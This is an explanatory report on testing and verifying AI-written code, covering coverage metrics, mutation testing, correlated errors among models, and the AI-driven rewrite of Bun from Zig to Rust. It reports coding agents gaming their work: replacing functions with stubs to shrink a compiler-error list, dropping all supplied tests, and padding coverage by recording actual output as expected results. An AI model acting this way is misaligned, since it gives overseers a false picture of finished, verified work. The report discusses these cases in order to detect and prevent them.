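The compiled program can also contain code that isn't written explicitly in the source. For example, one line of Ada that fills an array may become a loop with its own branches. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement might cover 75% or less of the compiled statements. For Level A software, engineers must therefore identify any compiled code that they can't trace to the source and verify it separately. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) takes 545 pages to do this for one version of one compiler. It lists array initialisation, range checks and conversions from real numbers to integers among the constructs that need extra verification. A model's rewrite that introduces such constructs adds to this work, even if the new source is shorter.

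In *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) found that measuring branch coverage on the compiled program doesn't replace modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). C stops evaluating a decision as soon as it knows the outcome, so the compiled code for (a && b) || c typically has a separate branch for each condition. Three tests, with a, b and c set to TTF, TFT and FTF, send every branch both ways. But no two of them show that b independently affects the outcome, as MC/DC requires, and all three would pass even if the program ignored b.

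### Full coverage of a faulty program

Suppose a model puts the brackets in the wrong place and writes a && (b || c). The four tests in the table still pass and achieve 100% MC/DC for the faulty decision, but the emergency button does nothing when nobody is inside the fence. If the engineers had isolated c with FTT instead of TFT, the tests would still have achieved full MC/DC for the correct code and would have caught the mistake.

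Coverage can also miss a wrong operator or limit in a comparison. If a car must warn its driver at any speed above 120, tests at 100 and 150 cover both outcomes of `speed > 120`. They would still pass if the code warned at 120 or above, or only above 140. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing a comparison at the limit and just to either side of it, here at 119, 120 and 121. MC/DC requires only two tests, at any distance from the limit.

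Coverage also can't reveal missing code. If a model omits a check for a stop signal while the arm calibrates itself, tests can still cover all the code it wrote. Only a test derived from the requirement would find the omission. Coverage is more useful for finding code that nobody asked for. If the model adds a feature that restarts the arm automatically, tests derived from the requirements probably won't run it, so the report will show it as uncovered. The engineers then have to remove the feature or write a requirement for it.

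They lose that warning if they ask a model to add tests until coverage reaches 100%. The model can read the restart code, write a test that runs it and record whatever happens as the expected result. Under DO-178B, tests written from the source code do not count as evidence of coverage, partly because people who write tests this way tend to treat the program's actual output as correct. A test with no expected result raises coverage just as much. Under the aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, code therefore counts as exercised only if a test has also compared its behaviour with the requirement.

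### Coverage after a rewrite

Coverage depends on how a program is written as well as what it does, so tests that fully covered the original may not cover a rewrite. For example, a model might speed up a search by adding a special case for tables with fewer than eight entries. If the old tests all use larger tables, they will never run the special case. The engineers will notice this only if they measure coverage again.

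A rewrite can also make full coverage easier to achieve. Suppose a model replaces the decision about the robot arm with a table that holds the answer for each combination of a, b and c:

```c
const bool cut[8] = {0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1};

if (cut[4*a + 2*b + c]) {
    cut_power();
}
```

This decision has a single condition, so two tests now achieve full MC/DC, but they use only two of the table's eight entries. The original four tests use only four. One of the entries they miss covers a press of the button when nobody is inside and the arm is still. If the model put a 0 there, the original four tests would all still pass with 100% coverage. Engineers should test all eight entries, even though full coverage doesn't require it.

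Splitting a decision has a milder effect. Hayhurst and colleagues compare E = (B or C) and D with a version that first stores the result of (B or C) in a variable, then combines that variable with D. Three tests achieve MC/DC for both short statements but not for the single long one, because none of them shows that C can change the final result. Programmers often split long expressions to make them readable, and a model might do the same.

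### Mutation testing

Mutation testing, which Hassnain used to judge his own tests, works like this:

1. Run the tests on the program and confirm that they pass.
2. Make a copy with one small change, such as a different operator or constant.
3. Run the tests on the copy, which is called a mutant.
4. If any test fails, count the mutant as caught. Otherwise it has survived.
5. Repeat with other changes, and divide the number caught by the total.
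6. Examine the survivors and add tests for those that matter.

For the speed warning, with tests at 100 and 150, five mutants might give these results:

| Change to the code | Test at 100 | Test at 150 | Mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn at 120 or above | passes | passes | survives |
| Warn above 121 | passes | passes | survives |
| Warn below 120 | fails | fails | caught |
| Always warn | fails | passes | caught |
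| Never warn | passes | fails | caught |

The two tests have full branch coverage but a mutation score of only 60%. Tests at 120 and 121 would catch the two survivors.

Some mutants survive any test because they behave exactly like the original code. If speeds are whole numbers, "121 or above" means the same as "above 120". No algorithm can recognise every such case, so a person often has to examine the survivors. The method is also slow. Tests that take two minutes to run once would take about a week to run on 5,000 mutants, one after another. A tool can only change code that exists, so mutation testing is no better than coverage at finding a requirement that nobody implemented.

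*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports both coverage and mutation scores for tests of 224 programming-contest problems. One GPT-5-mini agent wrote scripts that generated inputs, another checked that the inputs obeyed the rules of the problem, and solutions written by people supplied the expected outputs. The researchers also improved a few test sets by hand. With about 31 tests per problem, the test sets covered 96.7% of lines and 94.8% of branches, but caught only 86.1% of mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate changes. Some of the mutants they missed were equivalent to the original program, so the tests were somewhat better than that score suggests.

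*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports an experiment in which GPT-5 wrote tests, including their expected results, from only the requirements and a description of the data. The researchers ran the tests on thousands of faulty specifications written by students, whose mistakes are more realistic than planted ones. With one example that should pass and one that should fail for each requirement, the tests missed 38% of the faulty specifications on average. With five of each, they missed 6.4%, although they caught every faulty specification for only five of the 35 requirements. These figures are a best case for GPT-5, because they exclude requirements for which any of its tests was invalid.

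### When one model writes both the code and the tests

Suppose a model misreads "above 120" as "120 or above". It writes speed >= 120 and a test that expects a warning at exactly 120. The test passes, coverage is complete, and the mutation score is high because the test fails if >= is changed to >. These measures compare the tests with the code, so none of them can show that both are wrong.

When a model's code passes tests the model wrote, that is weak evidence that the code is correct. In Jacopin's experiment with a priority queue, all nine models passed every test they had written for their own Python code. When he supplied 28 tests for a Rust version, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote code that compiled but left out all 28 tests, while Opus 4.6 kept them. A team that lets a model edit its test files should at least check that the number of tests has not fallen.

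A test writer who can't see the code can't copy its output, but can still misread the requirements. One requirement given to GPT-5 was "A professor cannot teach colleagues". The researchers' answer defines colleagues as professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 took the word to mean any other professor, so all nine examples of forbidden cases it wrote over three runs were wrong. Many students had made the same mistake, and a program written by one of them would have passed GPT-5's tests.

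### Knight and Leveson's experiment

The expected result in a test is, in effect, the output of a second version of the program, even if the test's author worked it out by hand. The more often separate authors make the same mistake, the weaker the evidence a passing test gives that the program is correct.

Some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by running several independently written versions and taking a majority vote, a method called N-version programming. Others proposed running two versions on many tests and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed. Both ideas rely on different versions rarely failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

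Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, and told them not to discuss it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared each version's 241 output values per input with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

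Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs. Eight versions failed together on two inputs. About half of the faults occurred in two or more versions, including versions from both universities. For example, several students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, but forgot that it can be 0 as well as 180 degrees.

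Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. They also warned that one small program might not be typical. In their view, the result did not show that N-version programming is useless, but its benefits might be smaller than the theory predicted.

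### Correlated errors among current models

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with the same specification and five coding agents running 23 models between them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each combination of agent and model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

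| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted versions | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

The agents seem closer to independence than the students, but this is largely because one very poor version failed 10,469 times, so many of its failures would coincide with others by chance alone. Among the Rust versions, at least two failed together on 419 inputs, when about five such inputs would be expected by chance.

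Most of the failing versions had the same fault. They had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points are almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Different models made this mistake in all three languages.

Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups. But when at least two versions in a group shared the circle mistake, the wrong answer won the vote, and the worst groups failed on 419 inputs. None of the 11 accepted versions written by OpenAI's Codex failed, so choosing a better agent would have helped more than voting among average ones.

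Nogueira and colleagues found the same pattern in programs that twelve models wrote in five languages for 224 problems. They removed programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. In about 66% of pairs, the two programs failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. For unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, this share rose to 72%. The researchers also inspected faulty programs by hand and found that even those that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

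The study left out the largest models and used problems that models often got partly wrong, so the numbers may not apply to the best current systems. Its comparison of sources of variety is more useful to a safety team. Voting among three versions from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, compared with 44% for groups that mixed models. Varying only the instructions made almost no difference, which suggests that telling the same model to "act as an independent tester" would add little independence.

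### What makes tests more independent

Tests are more likely to expose a mistake if a different model or person writes them from the requirements than if the code's author writes them. GPT-5 wrote tests without access to the students' specifications, and those tests caught most of the faulty ones. Testing may be easier to get right than programming, because someone can know that three particular points fit inside a circle without knowing a formula that works for any three points. The experiments with several versions of a program measured errors in the programs rather than in tests, so they may overstate how often a tester would repeat the programmer's mistake.

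Using people does not guarantee independence either, as Knight and Leveson's students showed. A second author helps most when the two disagree, because the disagreement exposes an ambiguous requirement. If both misread it, as GPT-5 and many students did with "colleagues", more tests from either will not help. Someone who knows what the system is for has to review the requirement and the expected results. For the speed warning, an engineer can do this in a few minutes by writing down the right answers for 119, 120 and 121 before anyone writes the code.

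In a rewrite, the expected results can come from the original program, as in differential testing, so the model's reading of the requirements does not affect them. The engineers can measure coverage on both programs and add inputs for any code in either program that has not run. For the lookup table, they can run all eight combinations through the old decision and compare the answers with the table's.

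## What happened when a large program was rewritten by AI?

In May 2026, coding agents running Anthropic's Claude rewrote Bun, a program of more than half a million lines, in 11 days. Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It isn't safety-critical, but its developers have documented in unusual detail how the agents worked and what they got wrong. The main account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), is by Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and directed the rewrite. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model he used, so he has an interest in making the result look good.

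The old version was in Zig, which requires programmers to free memory themselves. Bun's developers kept finding places where it used memory after freeing it, freed the same memory twice, or forgot to free it when an operation failed. Rust's compiler rejects the first two mistakes in ordinary code, and Rust normally frees memory automatically. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it by hand.

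### From Zig to Rust in 11 days

Sumner wanted a literal translation of all 535,496 lines, with the same architecture, so that his team would still recognise the code. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how each common Zig pattern should look in Rust, which produced a 600-line porting guide. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes some of its rules, including one that agents must not use raw pointers, which Rust doesn't check, just to silence the compiler. Agents then worked out how long the memory referred to by each field of every data structure has to stay valid, and recorded these lifetimes in a table. Rust needs this information, but Zig code doesn't state it.

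Before translating all 1,448 files, Sumner tested the process on three. One agent translated each file, two others reviewed the translation and a fourth applied their corrections. The full run went wrong within about two minutes because agents sharing a copy of the code were setting aside or discarding one another's unsaved work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each, so about 64 agents ran at a time.

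The reviewing agents saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. One of them found a fault in code that handed a block of memory to libuv, a C library, to close. libuv closes the block slightly later, but Rust frees a block as soon as the function that owns it has finished with it. The library would have used memory that Rust had already freed, then freed it again. The compiler had accepted the code because it can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

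The first complete translation didn't compile. After the agents had resolved circular dependencies between modules, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. Sumner had asked them to get every part to compile, and some did so by replacing the functions that caused errors with stubs, which compile but don't do the function's job. This shortened the list without advancing the translation. Some agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph-long excuse, and says both habits stopped within hours.

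Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. In the first runs on the team's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the new code into the main version on 14 May, once the whole suite passed on all six platforms. The suite makes about 1.39 million assertions, or individual checks, on Linux, 1.26 million on macOS and 1.01 million on Windows. At list prices, the work up to the merge would have cost about $165,000.

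Sumner says that his team skipped and deleted no tests. Critics quoted in heise's *AI Porting* complained that someone had changed old tests so that the Rust version would pass. Someone has to examine each change of this kind, but it can be legitimate. For example, one test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack space. The Rust version used less stack and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

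No person reviewed the whole translation. Sumner read much of it alongside the original Zig code and checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies. The change added just over a million lines, and reading them all in 11 days would have required a pace of about 64 lines a minute, day and night.

### Four faults that got through

By 8 July the team knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. These were things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. Each had got past the compiler, the reviewing agents and the test suite. Sumner explains four of them and says most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different.

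**A call that disappeared.** Programmers use assertions inside a program to check that something is true while it runs. In simplified form, the two versions of one such line were:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == index);           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index);   // Rust
```

The function in brackets also adds a file to the list that Bun uses to update a web page while a developer edits it. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the call inside it always runs. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and the call inside it from release builds, the versions that users receive. The feature therefore worked in the developers' debug builds but broke for some users.

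Testing this feature in the release build would have exposed the fault, but coverage measured on a debug build would have shown the line as executed. An automatic checker could also have found it without running the code, because a Rust function's declaration usually shows whether it can modify its arguments. C has the same trap, because a common compiler setting removes its standard `assert`. An embedded team should run its tests on the exact build it will ship.

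UTF-16 is a text format that uses two bytes for most characters. The Zig version of Bun ignored the last byte of UTF-16 text that had an odd number of bytes. The agents replaced the Zig helper with a Rust library function that stops the program if a byte is left over, so a damaged text file could crash Bun.

Fuzzing should find this fault quickly. It occurs only when the input starts with a two-byte mark that identifies the format and has an odd length. Random data would start with that mark about once in 65,536 tries, and at 10,000 inputs a second, meeting both conditions would take about 13 seconds on average. But a generator that produced only valid UTF-16 would never find the fault, because valid text always has an even number of bytes.

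Bun keeps long file names in a list and adds blocks of space when the list fills up. In the Zig version, each block held 2,048 names. In the Rust version, an agent set this to 64 as a temporary value, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the real one, but nobody replaced it. The maximum number of names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272. These figures fit a first list of 8,192 names followed by up to 4,095 blocks (8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272).

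Some real projects exceeded the new limit, which exposed an older mistake. The Zig code could try to use one block more than the array had room for, but nobody had reached the 8.4 million names needed to trigger this. The agents copied the mistake into the Rust version. Rust checks each array position, so it stopped the program. The Zig version on Linux and macOS had those checks switched off and would have written over other memory. For Bun, a crash is usually better than overwritten memory, but on a robot controller a crash could also be a hazard.

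Ordinary fuzzing would almost certainly have missed this fault, because it rarely creates hundreds of thousands of file names in one run. Full coverage wouldn't have helped either, since the same lines run whether the number is 64 or 2,048. Mutation testing makes this kind of change to constants, and Bun's test suite would not have detected this one. A test at the list's stated capacity would have caught the fault, as would a rule against releasing code with unresolved placeholders, which takes only a text search to enforce.

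Bun's messages use markers such as `<r>` to switch colours on and off. The Zig version processed these markers during compilation, before inserting any data into the message. The first Rust version inserted the data and then looked for markers in the finished text. When the data was a link that ended in a backslash, Bun misread the next marker and printed the marker's letter, so the package "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr". The agents fixed this with a Rust macro that processes the markers during compilation, as the Zig version had.

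Comparing the exact output of both versions would have shown the extra letter for any package printed this way. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) supports the rewrite and uses two AI models to judge the technical arguments, but it counts this fault in Zig's favour because Zig's design had ruled it out. Translating each line correctly isn't enough when the original's safety depends on the stage at which something happens.

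A refinement proof would in principle have exposed all four faults, but Bun is too large for one. It is about 1,700 times as long as the image-compression library that took Kim and colleagues' tool many hours to process.

### Unsafe code in the Rust version

Rust's memory guarantees don't fully apply inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where the programmer is responsible for some of the checks. In July Bun's Rust code contained about 13,000 uses of the word, and about 4% of its lines were inside such blocks. Sumner says that 78% of the blocks are a single line, typically a call to a C library or a pointer received from C++. Reviewers can at least search for the word to find places to examine, whereas Zig has no such marking. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen), a long-time user argues that so many unsafe blocks undermine the reason for the rewrite.

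A more serious problem is code that isn't marked unsafe but should be. According to wiggels-dev, someone filed a bug report on 15 May, the day after the merge, saying that the code failed even basic checks with Miri, a tool that runs Rust code step by step and reports undefined behaviour. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* explains the example, a function that stored a reference to a piece of text without recording how long the text would exist. A caller could free the text, ask for it again and receive a reference to freed memory. Bun had adopted Rust to prevent this kind of mistake, but the compiler accepted it because the function wasn't marked unsafe.

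The example showed that a caller could trigger undefined behaviour, but not that Bun itself ever did. According to abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), one proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe. This would warn programmers about the danger but not remove it.

Within three days of the merge, Sumner had added Miri tests for selected parts of Bun and fixed a serious fault in how one data structure shared memory, as Changelog's *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026) records. In the same week the developers fixed 36 security problems that an attacker could have reached, according to Changelog's *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), though some may have come from the Zig code. Miri can't check all of Bun. It examines only the runs it is given, and Rust's documentation says that it doesn't support networking and can't establish that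 code is free of undefined behaviour for every possible caller.

Anthropic's security-review tool has since reviewed the code 11 times, and the team now fuzzes every parser in Bun around the clock. By July the fuzzer had run the parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. An agent writes each fix and a person reviews it. Sumner doesn't mention running the Zig parsers on the same inputs to compare results. Without that comparison, or some other way to check the output, a fuzzer finds crashes but misses parsers that return the wrong value without crashing.

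### What users found

Anthropic put the Rust version of Bun into its own product, Claude Code, on 17 June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy, as he describes in *9 posts tagged “bun”* (Willison, 2026). This was substantial use, although a coding assistant uses only some of Bun's functions.

Prisma, a database company, tested the new Rust version because the old Zig version kept failing in its hosting service. A script that repeatedly read the same file used more than 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds on the Zig version, but stayed below about 118 MiB for 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. The Rust version also no longer had a fault that left programs waiting forever on dead database connections. Prisma makes no claim beyond the failures it tested, and adds that people still need to audit the unsafe code and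 review the translation.

The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on 20 August, after the team had missed several announced dates. By then it was more than a translation. Bun (2026) lists over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3.0 and many new features, and the release notes describe dozens of deliberate changes in behaviour. For example, a program that asked for network port 65,536, one more than the maximum, used to get port 65,535, but Bun now reports an error.

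These changes make it hard to judge the port from users' experience. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) reports four things that broke when a Japanese engineer moved two projects from 1.3.14 to 1.4.4. One function was gone, reading from a paused stream returned one piece of the data instead of all of it, and the configuration file had to follow stricter rules. The fourth problem involved text received from C code. All four look like intended changes rather than translation errors, and none required new program logic. Trigger.dev, a hosting company, moved from 1.3.3 to 1.4.4 in October. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) mentions security fixes in that version, but the two it names concern a compression library and a list of trusted certificates, not the translation.

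A safety team would do better to translate the program first and improve it in a later release. If the first release is meant to behave exactly like the old program, any difference is either an error or a documented exception. Once the team has also changed dozens of behaviours on purpose, it has to investigate each difference.

### Were the tests enough?

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, argues that if the test suite had missed so many bugs in the Zig version, it couldn't be relied on to catch bugs in a million lines that nobody had reviewed. He also disputes Sumner's statement that the team was fuzzing Bun before the rewrite, and says the team had told him it was not.

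Kelley is right that the test suite was insufficient, as the 19 regressions show, but the tests weren't the only evidence. The agents translated existing code line by line, so the reviewers could compare each file with its original, which is much easier than judging new code. Nineteen known regressions in half a million lines also suggest that most of the translation was faithful. That total includes only regressions reported by July, before the stable release, and a rare fault could remain hidden for years. That risk is tolerable in a JavaScript runtime, where the developers can send out a fix the next day.

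Others credit the conditions as much as the model. The Pragmatic Engineer concludes that such a rewrite needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a large budget. Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks it undersells the result to say that having the old version as an oracle made the job simple, because a team that builds a good verification system can let an AI refine a complex program until it works. For safety-critical software, building that system is most of the work. Many old embedded programs have no test suite comparable to Bun's 60,000 tests, so their owners would have to write the tests before an agent could start.

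A commenter in a Zig forum thread, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, points out that the $165,000 bought a literal copy that still needs reworking, while a traditional rewrite would have produced finished, idiomatic Rust. AkitaOnRails adds that restructuring the Zig code might have prevented many of the same memory faults, and that nobody knows which approach would have been cheaper.

### Why not write a translator?

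If the aim was a literal translation, the team could have written an ordinary program to do it. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Bun Rust rewrite* proposed using fixed rules to map each Zig construct to a Rust one, or chaining existing tools to translate Zig to C and then C to Rust. The output would be the same every time and, if the rules were correct, could be trusted as much as the input.

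Another advantage of fixed rules is that their mistakes are systematic. If a translator turned every Zig assertion into a `debug_assert!`, every call inside an assertion would be missing from the release build, and a test would probably fail. Correcting that one rule would fix every case. An agent can translate 500 assertions correctly and get the next one wrong, so its errors are harder to find. The porting guide was also a set of translation rules, but it was written in English, and 64 agents each had to interpret it.

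Sumner doesn't say whether he considered a translator, but his goals suggest why he might have rejected it. Fixed rules would have turned Zig's pointers into Rust's raw pointers, so almost all of the code would have been unsafe. Deciding which part of the program owns each piece of memory requires understanding the surrounding code, which is why Sumner used agents to build the lifetime table. A translator could still handle the constructs that have an exact equivalent, leaving the cases that need judgement to agents and the people checking them.

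### A port with a stricter comparison

In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026), the founder of the open-source web browser Ladybird, describes how he used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to translate part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part reads a JavaScript program, builds a tree of its structure and produces bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine runs. The translation came to about 25,000 lines and took two weeks. Kling chose what to translate and in what order, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts.

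He required both versions to produce identical trees and identical bytecode. They did so on 52,898 standard tests and 12,461 of Ladybird's own. He also had the browser run both versions at once and compare their output for every script while he browsed the web. This is differential testing on inputs from real use, without normalising the outputs before comparing them. Ladybird (2026) switched the Rust version on by default on all platforms the same month.

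This byte-for-byte comparison checks more than Bun's assertions did, because each assertion checks only one value that someone chose, while the comparison also reveals differences that nobody expected. The drawback is that the Rust code had to copy even the way the C++ version assigned values to registers, and Kling has postponed simplifying that code until the project retires the old version. The method also suits this component unusually well, because the component turns text into bytecode without involving a network, clock or other program, and its code is about a twentieth the size of Bun's.

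Several parts of Bun, such as its parsers and text decoder, could have had the same treatment because they also turn one piece of data into another. Running the Zig and Rust versions side by side would have revealed the odd-byte crash on the first input that triggered it, but the wrong block size only when a project had more than 270,272 file names.

The Bun team used a stricter comparison for a later port, a new version of Microsoft's TypeScript type checker. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that the port passes all 51,210 official checks. The team considered this insufficient for such a complex program, so it also took 72 open-source projects, deliberately broke their configuration, and compared the errors that the old and new checkers reported. Each error had to match in file, line, column and code.

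## Is AI-written code less safe than code written by people?

The Bun team found 19 regressions in its AI translation, but nobody knows how many the three engineers would have introduced in a year of translating by hand. A fair comparison must give people and models the same tasks and apply the same checks to their code. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares them in this way on 851 tasks from programming competitions. Three open-weight models (Gemma 3, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) each wrote three C++ programs per task, and the study added up to two human solutions per task, all accepted by the competitions. Discarding unusable model responses left 8,918 programs, 1,695 of them written by people.

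### Four checks with different answers

The researchers ran the programs on each task's public tests, where there were any. Sanitizers, which add checks to the compiled program, reported memory errors and integer overflows during these runs. Two static analysers searched the source code for suspicious patterns without running it. ESBMC, a bounded model checker, looked for inputs that cause an error within ten passes of a loop.

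| Check | Models' programs with a finding | People's programs with a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser cppcheck | 38% | 45% |
| Static analyser clang-tidy | 30% | 59% |
| Sanitizers (programs that compiled) | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| ESBMC (programs it could decide) | 57% | 60% |

The sanitizer result deserves the most weight because each report is an error that actually occurred. The gap is partly because the models' programs failed more tests, and failing programs tend to have more of these errors. After Mahmud and colleagues adjusted for this and for differences between tasks, the odds of an error (programs with one divided by programs without) were still 2.15 times as high for the models, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.52 to 3.03. Each model's rate varied by at most 1.8 percentage points across its three sets of programs, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the gap.

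The choice of human programs favours the people, though, because it leaves out their rejected attempts, while the models' first attempts all count. Among programs that passed every test, the order reversed, with sanitizers reporting errors in 3.6% of the human programs and 1.8% of the models'. But only 19% of the models' programs passed every test, compared with 75% of the human ones, and those 19% probably solved the easier tasks. A safety team would care more about the comparison of passing programs, since it wouldn't ship a program that fails its tests. But that comparison, with 41 faulty programs in total, is too small and too uneven to settle the matter.

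### Why the checks disagree

Of the programs that ran at least one test, 1,817 triggered a sanitizer or ESBMC, but only 120 triggered both. Two programs by Gemma show how the tools can disagree. One reads a number n and uses n − 1 as a loop limit. ESBMC reported an overflow for n = −2,147,483,648, an input the task doesn't allow. The other program counts its steps in a 32-bit integer. On three of the eight tests it took more than two billion steps, and a sanitizer reported that the counter overflowed. ESBMC examined only ten passes of the loop and found no error.

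ESBMC therefore reported many errors that could never occur, as VERT did without preconditions, and missed some that did occur. Both problems should be smaller in embedded code with stated input ranges and fixed loop limits. ESBMC also reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs. At first it could not read 90% of the human ones, mostly because competition programmers often include a convenience file that ESBMC rejects. Replacing that line and making two other small edits cut the unreadable share to about 22%. Without these edits, the comparison would have excluded most of the human programs for reasons unrelated to safety.

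Most of cppcheck's warnings were about code quality, such as a value that the program stores but never uses. Longer programs get more of these warnings whoever writes them, and length predicted the warnings much better than authorship did. A company that relied on static analysis alone would have concluded that the models' code was at least as safe as the human code.

### Generated car code that outscored the engineers

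Zinovyeva and colleagues compared models with professional engineers instead of competition programmers. They took 822 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, 574 in C and 248 in C++, and had models write their own versions from the documentation and requirements. Automatic checkers then counted violations of coding and architecture rules per function. The coding rules cover matters such as checking a pointer before use, and the architecture rules cover how modules fit together.

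| Author | C, coding | C, architecture | C++, coding | C++, architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, further trained on AUMOVIO's code | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, every model's code scored better than the engineers' code, which was already in production vehicles. Zinovyeva and colleagues don't conclude that the generated C was better. Their checkers search for text patterns and don't analyze what happens in other functions. Suppose the robot arm's stop function receives a pointer to the sensor data, and its only caller always passes a valid one. An engineer who knows this may leave out the null check, and the checker counts a violation. A model without access to the caller's code adds the check and scores better.

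The extra check takes up memory and complicates the timing analysis. It can also do harm, because the model's code determines what happens when the pointer is null. If the function simply returns, the arm keeps moving. The models had another advantage because their prompts included the checkers' scoring rules, with examples.

The engineers did best on the C++ coding rules, where following the company's conventions counts more than local checks. The researchers didn't compile or test any of the generated functions, so the study compares styles of code and doesn't show whose code would fail more often.

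### Compliance with MISRA

Studies of the MISRA rules have a similar weakness, and they use much smaller programs. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) asked five free chatbots for checksum code that fully complied with MISRA C++. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, now more than two years old. Their programs were 52 to 69 lines long and had 13 to 67 violations each. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations but didn't compile. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line that listed eight bytes of test data, so the totals are a poor measure of danger.

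*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026) tested six newer tools in December 2025, giving each tool two tasks in C three times. On the first task, a simple checksum, the tools averaged between 0.3 and 2.3 violations per program. The second task was to encode a message so that it contains no zero bytes, which requires careful handling of memory. The averages there ranged from 1 to about 15. Claude had the fewest violations, but only one of its three programs worked. All three of ChatGPT's programs worked, with an average of 5.3 violations. Three attempts are too few to rank the tools, but the results show that compliant code can be wrong.

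About half of the violations on the harder task concerned an advisory rule that a function should have only one exit point. Ordinary C code often leaves a function early when an error occurs, and models have learned from that code. Neither study included human-written programs. Companies that follow MISRA run this kind of analyser on all their code, so they would catch most violations before release, though dealing with them would take time.

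### Frontier models and embedded software

Mahmud and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and early 2025, and make no claim about frontier models. *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including newer ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.6, on tasks closer to embedded work. It used 598 programming tasks for small processors connected to simulated sensors, buttons and displays. When the models had only compiler messages as feedback, 99.7% of the tasks ended with a program that compiled, but 19.9% of those programs failed when they ran.

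In one task, the program had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and visible light every second. The agent set the wrong control bit, so the sensor never measured ultraviolet and the program always reported an ultraviolet level of zero. That reading is believable indoors, so the output looked correct. The agent discovered the fault only when it could raise the simulated ultraviolet level and saw that the reading stayed at zero.

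With this kind of control over the inputs, the agents passed 89.1% of tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol passed between 95% and 100%, depending on the processor and software framework. When the agents ran the program and read its output without changing the inputs, they improved little, fixing 7.1% of the tasks and breaking 6.1% that had worked before.

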